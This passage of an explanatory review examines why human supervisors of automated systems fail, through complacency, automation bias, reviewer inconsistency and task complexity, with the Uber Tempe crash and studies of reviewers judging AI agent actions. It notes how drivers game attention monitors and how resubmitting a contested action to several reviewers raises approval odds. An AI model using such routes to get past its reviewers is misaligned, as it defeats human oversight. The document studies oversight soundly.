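Hospital nurses make errors much more often than that when giving out drugs. *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2010) covers 98 nurses at two Australian hospitals, who were observed giving drugs 4,271 times. Interruptions occurred in just over half of these cases. Nurses made a clinical error, such as giving the wrong dose, in 25% of cases without an interruption and 39% of cases with three. Experience did not protect nurses against these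 errors. The error rate rose by a factor of about 1.5, well below the range in the table, and the high starting rate must be part of the reason. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out that more difficult patients caused both the interruptions and the errors.

### Looking without seeing

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

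The radiologists were looking for small round spots, not for a gorilla. Because the gorilla wasn't a disease, the experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists miss unexpected illness. But it suggests that a supervisor who searches hard for known problems can look straight at an unfamiliar one without noticing it. The reactor crew that overlooked the stopped pump, which no procedure had told them to look for, may have made a similar mistake. This matters most for people who supervise new systems, since nobody can list in advance all the ways such a system might fail.

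### Complacency and automation bias

A person supervising a machine that usually works has a reason to look elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two errors that can follow. Automation complacency is a shift of attention from a machine that is usually right to other work, and it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the person's attention. Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice.

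A radiologist who uses a program to mark suspicious spots on scans may be busy with other cases, barely look at a scan, and miss a tumour that the program failed to mark. This miss is due to complacency. If the program instead marks a harmless spot as cancer and the radiologist accepts it, the false alarm is due to automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make the same distinction between missing and incorrect advice. They examined how people respond to each the first time a previously reliable machine fails.

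Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a case of automation bias in a 2016 experiment where a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed the robot instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, even though it had malfunctioned earlier. Htin also recounts the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which looks more like complacency. The pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes while the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

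Complacency can come from sensible priorities as well as laziness. If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours and the other work is urgent, it makes sense to attend to the other work until the machine fails. A missed failure doesn't prove that the supervisor checked too rarely, because even well-chosen checks leave gaps. The incentive to look away grows as the machine improves. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on complacency. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

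Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can teach a supervisor that the machine may fail and what the failure would look like. But it doesn't give the supervisor more attention to divide, and each uneventful shift afterwards makes checking seem less necessary. The supervisor also has to remember an instruction to stay alert when their attention is already elsewhere.

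Changing the task seems more promising than urging operators to pay attention. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates complacency with a neural network, treats it as well established that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Complacency also depends on how much the machine's reliability varies, presumably because operators have less reason to stop checking a machine that performs inconsistently.

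### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber required the safety driver at the wheel to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

The safety operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. Her account had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In roughly the last three minutes before the collision, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet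 just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver:

| Seconds before impact | Driver | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Looks down at the console | No detection yet |
| 5.6 | Still looking down | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Still looking down | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay put or travel along the next lane |
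| 2.6 | Still looking down | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Still looking down | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Still looking down | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1.0 | Looks up | Still suppressing braking |
| 0.2 | Eyes on the road | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Starts to steer left | Disengages |

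The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded an object's past positions every time it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and never determined that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

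Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The driver got no alert during that second. When the delay ended, the software still could not prevent the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In signal detection terms, Uber had set a strict criterion for the software to reduce false alarms and relied on the driver to catch what it missed.

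An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to stop. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond. Full braking would have stopped the car short of her if it had begun at least about two seconds before impact. The driver looked up about a second too late, after looking away while the car travelled about 320 feet.

Uber had also removed several safeguards that might have prevented the collision or made it less severe:

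- Volvo had built the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Even without a response from the driver, the emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three.
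- Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber dropped this position after a new tablet made recording easier, which let it run more cars. The remaining driver then had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).
- Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera that faced the driver, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such reviews identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the video of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

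The division also had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. However, the driver had completed its three-week training course, which covered the phone ban and the limits of the system, and included practice with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her case fits Parasuraman and Manzey's definition only loosely, because she was distracted by entertainment she had chosen, not by other work. Htin attributes her behaviour to the vigilance decrement, but the show was playing before the car reached a public road, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Her 73 earlier trips on the route in automated mode seem to explain her behaviour better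 than the length of that night's watch.

Her response to an alert earlier in the trip supports this. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She may have come to rely on alerts to know when to look up. That works only if the system detects its own failures in time, and in the final emergency the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

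Uber settled with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023. Htin argues that she became a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for a badly designed system. The NTSB's findings partly support him, but they also leave little doubt that she chose to watch something other than the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

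### How drivers adapt to attention monitors

Ordinary drivers do a similar job with partial automation, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published two studies of these drivers, each a month long. In one, 29 volunteers drove Volvos with partial automation called Pilot Assist. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, they were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their hands and eyes while using it than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they got used to the system, and one of the three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

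IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* similarly describes another study, in which the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled over a month of using Pilot Assist. These comparisons may overstate the technology's effect, because drivers choose when to turn it on and may choose easy roads, where they would have relaxed anyway. But that would not readily explain why the same drivers became less attentive over the month.

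The second of the 2024 studies looked at how 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot responded to its reminders to pay attention. According to Quartz, Autopilot at the time relied on a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel to monitor the driver's attention. If it detected too little force, it issued a reminder, followed by stronger warnings and eventually an emergency slowdown. Many drivers quickly learned the timing of the reminders. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly prevented the stronger warnings.

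David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers will do what the system trains them to do, even if it teaches them that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". A force sensor doesn't measure attention, because someone watching a video can satisfy it with one hand. The NTSB had already asked six manufacturers, after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, to find better ways to sense drivers' engagement.

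A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool, but it also has a threshold. In the Tempe recordings, only 7 of the driver's last 23 downward glances lasted at least three seconds, so a chime set to sound after three seconds of looking away would not have sounded for the other 16. In the final glance, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact, which left roughly one second to see Herzberg and brake. The Tesla drivers took three times as long to respond to a reminder, though they faced no visible emergency. The report to a supervisor might have been more useful than the chime, because the driver's 26.5-second glance came more than 20 minutes before the crash.

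Cameras also record only where the eyes point. A daydreaming driver may face the road the whole time, and 12 of Drew, Võ and Wolfe's radiologists looked directly at the gorilla without reporting it. The undergraduates' reaction times became more uneven as their minds wandered, so a monitor might be able to detect this from a person's responses. But the students responded to a digit every couple of seconds, while a supervisor of a reliable machine may go hours without doing anything a monitor could time.

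## Inconsistency

A rested, attentive supervisor can still approve an action on Monday and stop an identical one on Thursday. A colleague might have stopped both. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such inconsistency "noise", and it is the subject of their book *Noise* (2021).

Inconsistency differs from bias, which Kahneman and Sibony (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, define as any predictable error that pushes judgement in a particular direction. Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, compares the two to faults in a bathroom scale. A biased scale always reads four kilograms too heavy, while an inconsistent one gives a different reading each time you step on it.

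### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise* divides inconsistency into three parts, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates with examples from the book:

- Level: some people are more severe than others on average. One judge gives longer sentences than another across all bank robberies.
- Pattern: people respond differently to particular cases, so they may rank the same cases in different orders. Two underwriters might charge the same on average but disagree about which client is the bigger risk.
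- Occasion: one person judges the same case differently at different times, like a radiologist who reads a mammogram one way today and another way next week.

To see how these combine with bias, suppose two reviewers score the danger of two actions proposed by a coding agent, from 0 to 100, on two different days.

| Action | True danger | Reviewer 1, first day | Reviewer 1, second day | Reviewer 2, first day | Reviewer 2, second day |
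|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old folder | 50 | 56 | 52 | 36 | 40 |
| Email a customer | 55 | 47 | 51 | 55 | 51 |

The reviewers underestimate the danger by 4 points on average, which is their bias. If each of the eight errors is squared, the average of the squares (the mean squared error) is 54. This always equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

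54 = 16 + 38

The equation holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero. The variance of 38 splits into 9 for level, 25 for pattern and 4 for occasion. Reviewer 1's average error is −1 and Reviewer 2's is −7, so each is 3 points from the overall average, and 3² is 9. After adjusting for this difference in level, Reviewer 1 scores the folder 5 points too high and the email 5 points too low, which gives the 25 for pattern. Reviewer 2 does the opposite, so they disagree about which action is more dangerous. Each score is also 2 points above or below that reviewer's own average for the action, which gives the 4 for occasion.

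Advisor Perspectives' *Understanding our dismal ability to forecast* (2021), a review of *Noise*, criticizes the book for never putting all four terms into one equation. Slides from the National Academies describe pattern as the largest of the three kinds of inconsistency.

Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. That may suit insurance premiums better than safety decisions, where a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. But inconsistency also harms simple decisions to approve or stop an action, because being too strict one day doesn't make up for being too lenient another. The reviewer in the first section's example caught 80% of dangerous actions and stopped 5% of harmless ones. If that reviewer's threshold drifted from day to day, with a standard deviation half that of their impressions, they would catch about 78% on average and stop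 about 7%, or roughly 20 more false alarms per 1,000 harmless actions.

### Judging the same case again

The best-known study in *Noise* was done at a large insurance company. Kahneman gave the same cases to 48 underwriters, whose executives expected their premiums to differ by roughly 10%, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. An interview in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* puts the average difference between two randomly chosen underwriters at about 50%, and other accounts put it at 55%. With a 55% difference, relative to the average of the two premiums, one underwriter might ask for $8,000 and another for $14,000. Experience did not appear to reduce the differences, Collins reports. The experiment could reveal this disagreement without knowing the correct premiums, but it could not measure bias without them. It also compared different people, so it doesn't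 show how often an underwriter would disagree with their own earlier price.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested whether fingerprint examiners make the same decision when they see the same prints again. Examiners decide whether a print from a crime scene and one from a known person come from the same finger. The researchers gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them so. Examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications (decisions that the prints come from the same finger) and 90.1% of their exclusions (decisions that they come from different fingers). Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

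These changes were concentrated on pairs that examiners had initially disagreed about. Examiners were initially unanimous about whether they could make an identification on 257 of 389 matching pairs. On the retest, at least one examiner changed their decision on only 2 of these pairs, but on 44 of the other 132. Examiners could also partly tell which decisions were unstable. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated no more than moderately difficult, but 69% of those they had rated difficult.

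Forgetting or new training over the seven months explains little of this inconsistency. When examiners happened to see the same crime-scene print twice within days, they gave the same answer about whether it was good enough for an identification 92.2% of the time. After seven months the figure was 89.7%.

The retest also included 226 pairs that the examiners had wrongly excluded the first time. They repeated only 30% of these errors, but they made new ones on other pairs, and their overall error rate did not change significantly. Most of the errors were therefore specific to one occasion. Still, 30% is well above the 8.8% rate at which these examiners wrongly excluded matching pairs in the first test, so errors were more likely on some pairs, or by some examiners, than others.

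Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 US pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from one slide per case and with no time limit. The pathologists' 6,900 diagnoses matched those of a panel of three experts 75.3% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. The study deliberately included many hard cases. CancerNetwork reports that researchers adjusted the results to the mix of biopsies in ordinary US practice and estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses.

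### Agreement statistics

Percentages like these can make reviewers look more consistent than they are, especially when nearly every case gets the same answer. Suppose two reviewers see the same 1,000 actions, and each approves 950 and stops 50. If they chose which ones to stop at random, they would still agree on about 905. If they agree on 920, only 10 of the 50 actions each reviewer stopped were stopped by both.

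Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.920 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If the reviewers had each stopped half the actions, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more reviewers. It takes the share of reviewer pairs who agree on each case, averages this share over all cases, and then corrects for chance. If three reviewers split two to one on a case, for example, one of the three pairs agrees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, but these cut-offs are conventions.

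Ulery and colleagues preferred plain percentages for their main results, because a realistic correction for chance requires assumptions about how randomness enters people's decisions. They also point out that both measures treat all disagreements as equally serious. A disagreement between "match" and "different fingers" counts the same as one between "match" and "inconclusive". A high kappa also doesn't mean that reviewers are right, since two people with the same bias can agree perfectly.

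### Is this agent's action risky?

Researchers have begun to apply these statistics to judgements of AI agents. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had three computer science students judge 156 actions proposed by an AI assistant, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting, and decide whether the assistant should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three gave the same answer in 79 cases, split two to one in 70 and gave three different answers in 7. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was 0.44 for the four responses and 0.54 for the simpler question of whether to act at all.

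The students disagreed partly about how far a user's request extends. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to check a calendar for conflicts, and the assistant proposes to move a meeting. Across twelve pairs of scenarios like this, 81% of the students' votes were for acting when the user had requested the action, and 53% when the user had asked for something narrower. But the drop was only 8 percentage points for one student and 58 for another.

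Human raters agreed more in other studies, including *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which is about agents that operate phones, and *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025).

| Study | Human raters | Question | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Three computer science students | Should the assistant act now? | 0.54 |
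| Shang and colleagues | Three per case, with a written rubric | Is the action safe? | 0.76 |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Two product-operations professionals | Is the action safe, unsafe or a failed attempt? | 0.69 to 0.85 (95% interval) |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | A trained panel of experts | Which steps are harmful? | 0.82 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different cases and Shang and colleagues' figure excludes ambiguous items. But agreement seems to be higher when someone has settled in advance what counts as harm. Shang and colleagues define safety relative to a particular risk in each scenario, and the experts in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* were trained and then worked from guidelines. Whether an assistant has enough permission to act is a more open question.

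In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three personas of a language model rated 125 actions by coding agents, with a kappa of 0.52. One persona was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Since Turan chose personas with different attitudes to risk, the kappa is weak evidence of how often human reviewers disagree.

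All of these figures compare raters with one another, so they don't measure how much one person varies over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests that individuals do vary. How closely people monitored their agents depended partly on trust, available time and fatigue, all of which can change from day to day.

### When the standard is contested

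If one fingerprint examiner says "match" and another says "different fingers", one of them is wrong, because the two prints either come from the same finger or they don't. When students disagree about the meeting, it is less clear that any of them is wrong. One may care more about saving the user time and another about leaving the user in control, and each may apply that view consistently. If there is no true answer, the bias in the equation above is undefined, but the variance can still be measured.

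Even so, the variation can be harmful. A summary of *Noise* for Next Big Idea Club describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. People disagree about the right sentence, but few would defend choosing it by lottery. A user could object for a similar reason if the outcome of their request depended on which reviewer was on duty. Inconsistency is also easy to exploit. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of approving a contested action, someone who can submit it to three reviewers in turn has a 66% chance of getting it approved.

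Asking the same people to judge the same cases again helps separate differences of principle from error, because a reviewer's reversal on the same facts usually isn't due to a difference in values. In the fingerprint study, examiners disagreed with themselves on non-matching pairs about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another, so most of what looked like a difference between experts was inconsistency within each of them. The studies above don't allow that comparison for agent actions. If most of the students' disagreement would persist on a second reading, it probably reflects different standards. The remedy would then be for the company or the user to choose one standard, since more careful reviewing wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

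Some apparent disagreement may come only from the scale. *Noisy Law* argues that when nothing defines the points on an open-ended scale, such as sums of money, people's judgements vary widely even if they don't disagree about anything meaningful. Two reviewers might rate an action's danger at 40 and 70 but both want to stop it. Reference cases with agreed scores would help show whether they really disagree.

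Experts also disagree about the reference answers that researchers use to score other people. The three members of Elmore and colleagues' panel independently gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of the biopsies, and settled the rest by discussion. In 17 of the 240 cases, their final answer differed from the most common diagnosis among the participants. For atypia in particular, pathologists have to draw a line across a continuous range of appearances, and some of the diagnoses counted as errors may be reasonable decisions to draw it elsewhere.

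### Averaging several judgements

When several people judge a case independently, their individual variations partly cancel out. The mean squared error of an average of n judgements is

bias² + variance / n

With the squared bias of 16 and variance of 38 from the example, four reviewers drawn from a large pool would reduce the error from 54 to 25.5. Adding more reviewers could not bring it below 16, because they would all tend to underestimate the danger. Asking one reviewer repeatedly would reduce the error to 50 at best, because it removes only the variation between occasions.

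*Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes a conversation in which Kahneman said that using 12 underwriters would eliminate the inconsistency and leave the bias. This slightly overstates the reduction, since the standard deviation would still be 29% of its original size.

Reviewers can vote on whether to approve or stop an action. Three independent reviewers who each catch 80% of dangerous actions and stop 5% of harmless ones would, by majority vote, catch about 90% and stop 0.7%. In the first section's batch of 1,000 actions, false alarms would fall from 50 to about 7, but the review would take three times the labour. Voting makes detection worse when each reviewer is more likely to miss a danger than to recognise it. If each has a 40% chance of recognising a particular danger, the majority will recognise it 35% of the time.

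Voting helps less than it would if reviewers' errors were independent, because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner would repeat 19% of wrong exclusions, about twice the rate expected from independent errors. A second examiner is still better than the same examiner looking again, since examiners repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions. The estimate assumes the second examiner doesn't know the first one's verdict. An examiner who knows it may go along with it.

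Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, simulated the effect of second opinions using the 6,900 biopsy diagnoses. When two pathologists read each case and a third settled any disagreement, the share of diagnoses that differed from the expert panel's fell from 24.7% to 18.1%, and kappa between readings rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Seeking a second opinion only when the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required it lowered the share to 19.2%, and using only pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week lowered it to 14.3%. For atypia, however, the share was 52% without second opinions and stayed above 34% under every strategy. Adding reviewers also can't correct an error that they all share, for instance because they rely on the same faulty tool.

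### Scoring rules and checklists

Another way to reduce inconsistency is to leave less to judgement. In a 2016 article that Collins discusses, Kahneman and three colleagues propose a "reasoned rule", a simple score based on a few relevant factors. A rule for agent actions might give one point if the action can't be undone, one if it affects other people and one if it goes beyond the request, and stop anything that scores two or more. Reviewers who agree on those facts will reach the same decision, but they may still disagree about the facts, especially what goes beyond a request. A checklist reduces inconsistency less, because everyone considers the same questions but each person decides how to weigh the answers.

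Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, report on 751 pathologists who learned to estimate the percentage of living tumour cells that a stain had marked on the membrane. Cut-offs at 1% and 50% help to determine treatment. Some of the pathologists rescored 15 cases the next day under new labels. Their two scores fell on the same side of the 1% cut-off 95.9% of the time, and of the 50% cut-off 91.4% of the time. However, the study had no untrained comparison group, its authors worked for the company that ran the training, and 30% of participants did not reach the required 85% agreement.

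In one case, the expert panel gave a score of 60%, but the participants' average was about 45%, and nearly half of them put the case below the 50% cut-off. Everyone used the same definition, but they still had to estimate the percentage by eye, and near a cut-off a small difference in the estimate reverses the decision.

A rule can also be perfectly consistent and still ignore what matters. As a deliberate counterexample, Pochampally wrote a crude rule for the assistant's actions that looks for phrases suggesting missing information and then for risky words. It matched the students' majority answer 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten AI models in the study, though Pochampally had seen the scenarios before writing it. Its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether a deletion could be undone.

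## Task complexity

Fingerprint examiners and pathologists were least consistent on hard cases, and complexity is one of the things that make a case hard. The word covers several properties of a task, which can increase separately. A programmer who reviews a coding agent's work may meet any of these:

- Number of items: the agent has changed forty files, and the programmer has to keep track of what each change does.
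- Dependence between steps: a change in the ninth file is harmful only because of something the agent renamed in the second.
- Ambiguity of the evidence: all the tests pass, either because the code is correct or because no test covers the faulty part.
- Depth of knowledge: the agent has altered an encryption routine, and only someone who understands cryptography can judge whether it is still secure.

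Xing and colleagues define task complexity as the demand a task places on mental resources such as attention and working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. The demand depends on how many items the person has to process, how varied they are and how they relate to one another. Their list of more than 30 attributes of complexity also includes ambiguous cues, tasks that need a high level of comprehension, and rare signals, even though a rare signal can be simple.

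Task complexity is different from unfamiliarity, workload and difficulty. Unfamiliarity depends on the person as well as the task. A cockpit is complex for every pilot but unfamiliar only to a new one. Workload is how much a person has to do in a given time, so 300 trivial approvals an hour are a heavy workload of simple tasks. Difficulty usually means how often people fail, and detecting a faint sound can be difficult without being complex. If researchers judged complexity by failure rates, complex tasks would cause more errors by definition. The more useful studies therefore set the complexity in advance, for example by counting the alarms on a panel.

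### Error rates for complexity and unfamiliarity

Xing and colleagues treat complexity and familiarity as separate factors. In most of the comparisons below, something besides the named factor may also have raised the error rate.

| Task | Simpler or more familiar | More complex or less familiar | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators notice an alarm | Dark alarm board: 0.2% (2 of 953) | Overloaded board: 3.9% (6 of 155) | Possible |
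| Reactor operators notice an alarm | Alarm draws attention to itself: 0.2% (4 of 1,872) | Operators have to look for it: 5.1% (9 of 177) | Possible |
| Pharmacists dispense medicine | Ordinary understanding: 3% | High level of comprehension: 15% | Yes, unspecified |
| Reactor operators diagnose a fault | Standard scenario: 0.8% (13 of 1,718) | Anomaly: 11.6% (8 of 69) | Possible |
| People diagnose a pattern | Predictable situation: 4% | Unpredictable situation: 12% | Task complexity |
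| Maintenance staff carry out a sequence of tasks | Frequent: 0.1% (3 of 3,067) | Extremely rare: 33% (1 of 3) | None apparent |

In simulator training, the reactor operators missed alarms about 18 times as often on an overloaded board as on a dark one. But a board usually fills up during a serious accident, when operators may also be stressed and short of time. The 1-in-7 error rate for transporting fuel assemblies, which the collection lists under complexity, also reflects time pressure and awkward equipment. Separating the effect of complexity from these other influences requires assuming how they combine.

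In the maintenance figures, staff wrongly recalled professional knowledge they needed during a procedure 2 times in 2,088 when the procedure was frequent and 6 times in 423 when it was rare. The error rate was about fifteen times as high for rare procedures. Xing and colleagues summarise these figures as running from 1 error in 10,000 for frequent, simple tasks to 1 in 3 for extremely rare ones, but this range is less well supported. The lowest maintenance rate in their table is 1 in 1,470. The 1 in 3 comes from one error in three attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

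The two rates for diagnosing patterns also don't isolate the effect of unpredictability, because the task was complex as well as unpredictable. The draft reports them inconsistently too. Its appendix gives a 4% rate from the same source for a different task, in which people responded to an X and held back for an O, and it omits the 12% rate.

The reactor operators' diagnoses are better evidence. They failed about as often in novel scenarios (7 of 800, 0.9%) as in standard ones, and much more often in scenarios classed as anomalies. Novelty may therefore matter less than whether the plant behaves as operators expect. A panel of experts similarly estimated that crews would dismiss or discount critical data 0.16% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 25% of the time once they had formed a mistaken idea of the situation.

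### Reactor crews and ambiguous evidence

*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reports how fourteen crews handled two versions of the same accident in a simulator at Halden, Norway. In both versions, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. In the complex version, a large steam pipe also broke at almost the same moment, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a ruptured tube were missing.

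Crews took an average of 16 minutes to isolate the generator in the basic version and 27 in the complex one. The researchers counted one crew as missing the 20-minute limit in the basic version and seven as missing the 25-minute limit in the complex version, although every crew eventually isolated the generator. In the complex version, the written procedures didn't lead most crews to the right diagnosis, so they had to infer it from the plant's readings, mainly a rising water level.

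The next task, cooling the reactor, was no harder in the complex version. One crew failed at it in the basic version and none did in the complex one. In the complex version, the broken pipe left only one way to cool the reactor. Crews in the basic version could also use a faster method, and four of them triggered an automatic protection system by using it. So a complex accident can include tasks that are simpler than usual.

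The largest difference came from a single indicator. Later in the complex version, a relief valve kept leaking after the crew had closed it. The panel showed the valve as open for seven crews, and all of them shut a second valve behind it, in 50 seconds on average. The panel showed it as closed for the other seven crews. None of them shut the second valve within the five-minute limit, and three never did.

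Pressure and water level in a nearby tank could have pointed to the leak, but the procedure sent crews to other steps, and clearer signs appeared only after the limit had passed, so careless checking is not the main explanation. Xing and colleagues mention the same problem in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the indications showed that the relief valves were closed although one was open. They also describe a simulator test in which two water-level gauges stuck at 14% and 16%. Crews had to start emergency cooling when the levels fell below 12%, and seven of ten failed to do so. Those crews were also busy with another attempt to restore cooling, so the stuck gauges may not explain every failure.

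Crews also seem to correct misunderstandings less often than slips. In another study in the collection, five US crews made 65 errors in three demanding emergencies. They recovered from 5 of their 18 errors in carrying out actions and 1 of their 17 errors of understanding. Misunderstandings may be harder to notice because a person may interpret each new reading to fit the mistake, whereas someone who presses the wrong button may soon see the wrong result.

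### Supervising several vehicles

A person who supervises several automated vehicles has more items to track, and two vehicles may need help at the same time. Suppose each vehicle runs for nine minutes on average before it needs a minute of help. Dividing the ten-minute cycle by one minute suggests that one operator can handle ten vehicles. But that would require the vehicles to take turns. If both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), queues form well before then:

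| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes |
| 20 | Over 99% | 10.0 minutes |

Beyond about fifteen vehicles, each additional one adds roughly a minute to the average wait. Whether that counts as a breakdown depends on how long a vehicle can safely wait. The operator must also find out what has happened to each vehicle before helping it. If that takes another minute, the simple limit falls from ten vehicles to between five and six.

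The measurements closest to safety supervision in the collection by Xing and colleagues come from simulated air traffic control. Navy controllers let aircraft come too close together in 4% of cases when traffic was light and 9% when it was heavy, but they were also poorly trained. In an experiment where military personnel had to respond to competing signals, the error rate was at most 5% with ten or fewer warning indicators, 10% to 20% with 11 to 40, and 25% with more than 40. Signals on a panel are simpler than vehicles, though, and the operator doesn't have to remember where each one is going.

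Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a still broader job, in which a submarine technician watches a network of nearly 1,000 nodes while tracking nearby vessels. They propose estimating the technician's cognitive load from the submarine's situation and treating it as high when there are more than 15 vessels to track. They present this threshold as a starting point that still needs calibration.

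### Reviewing complex AI output

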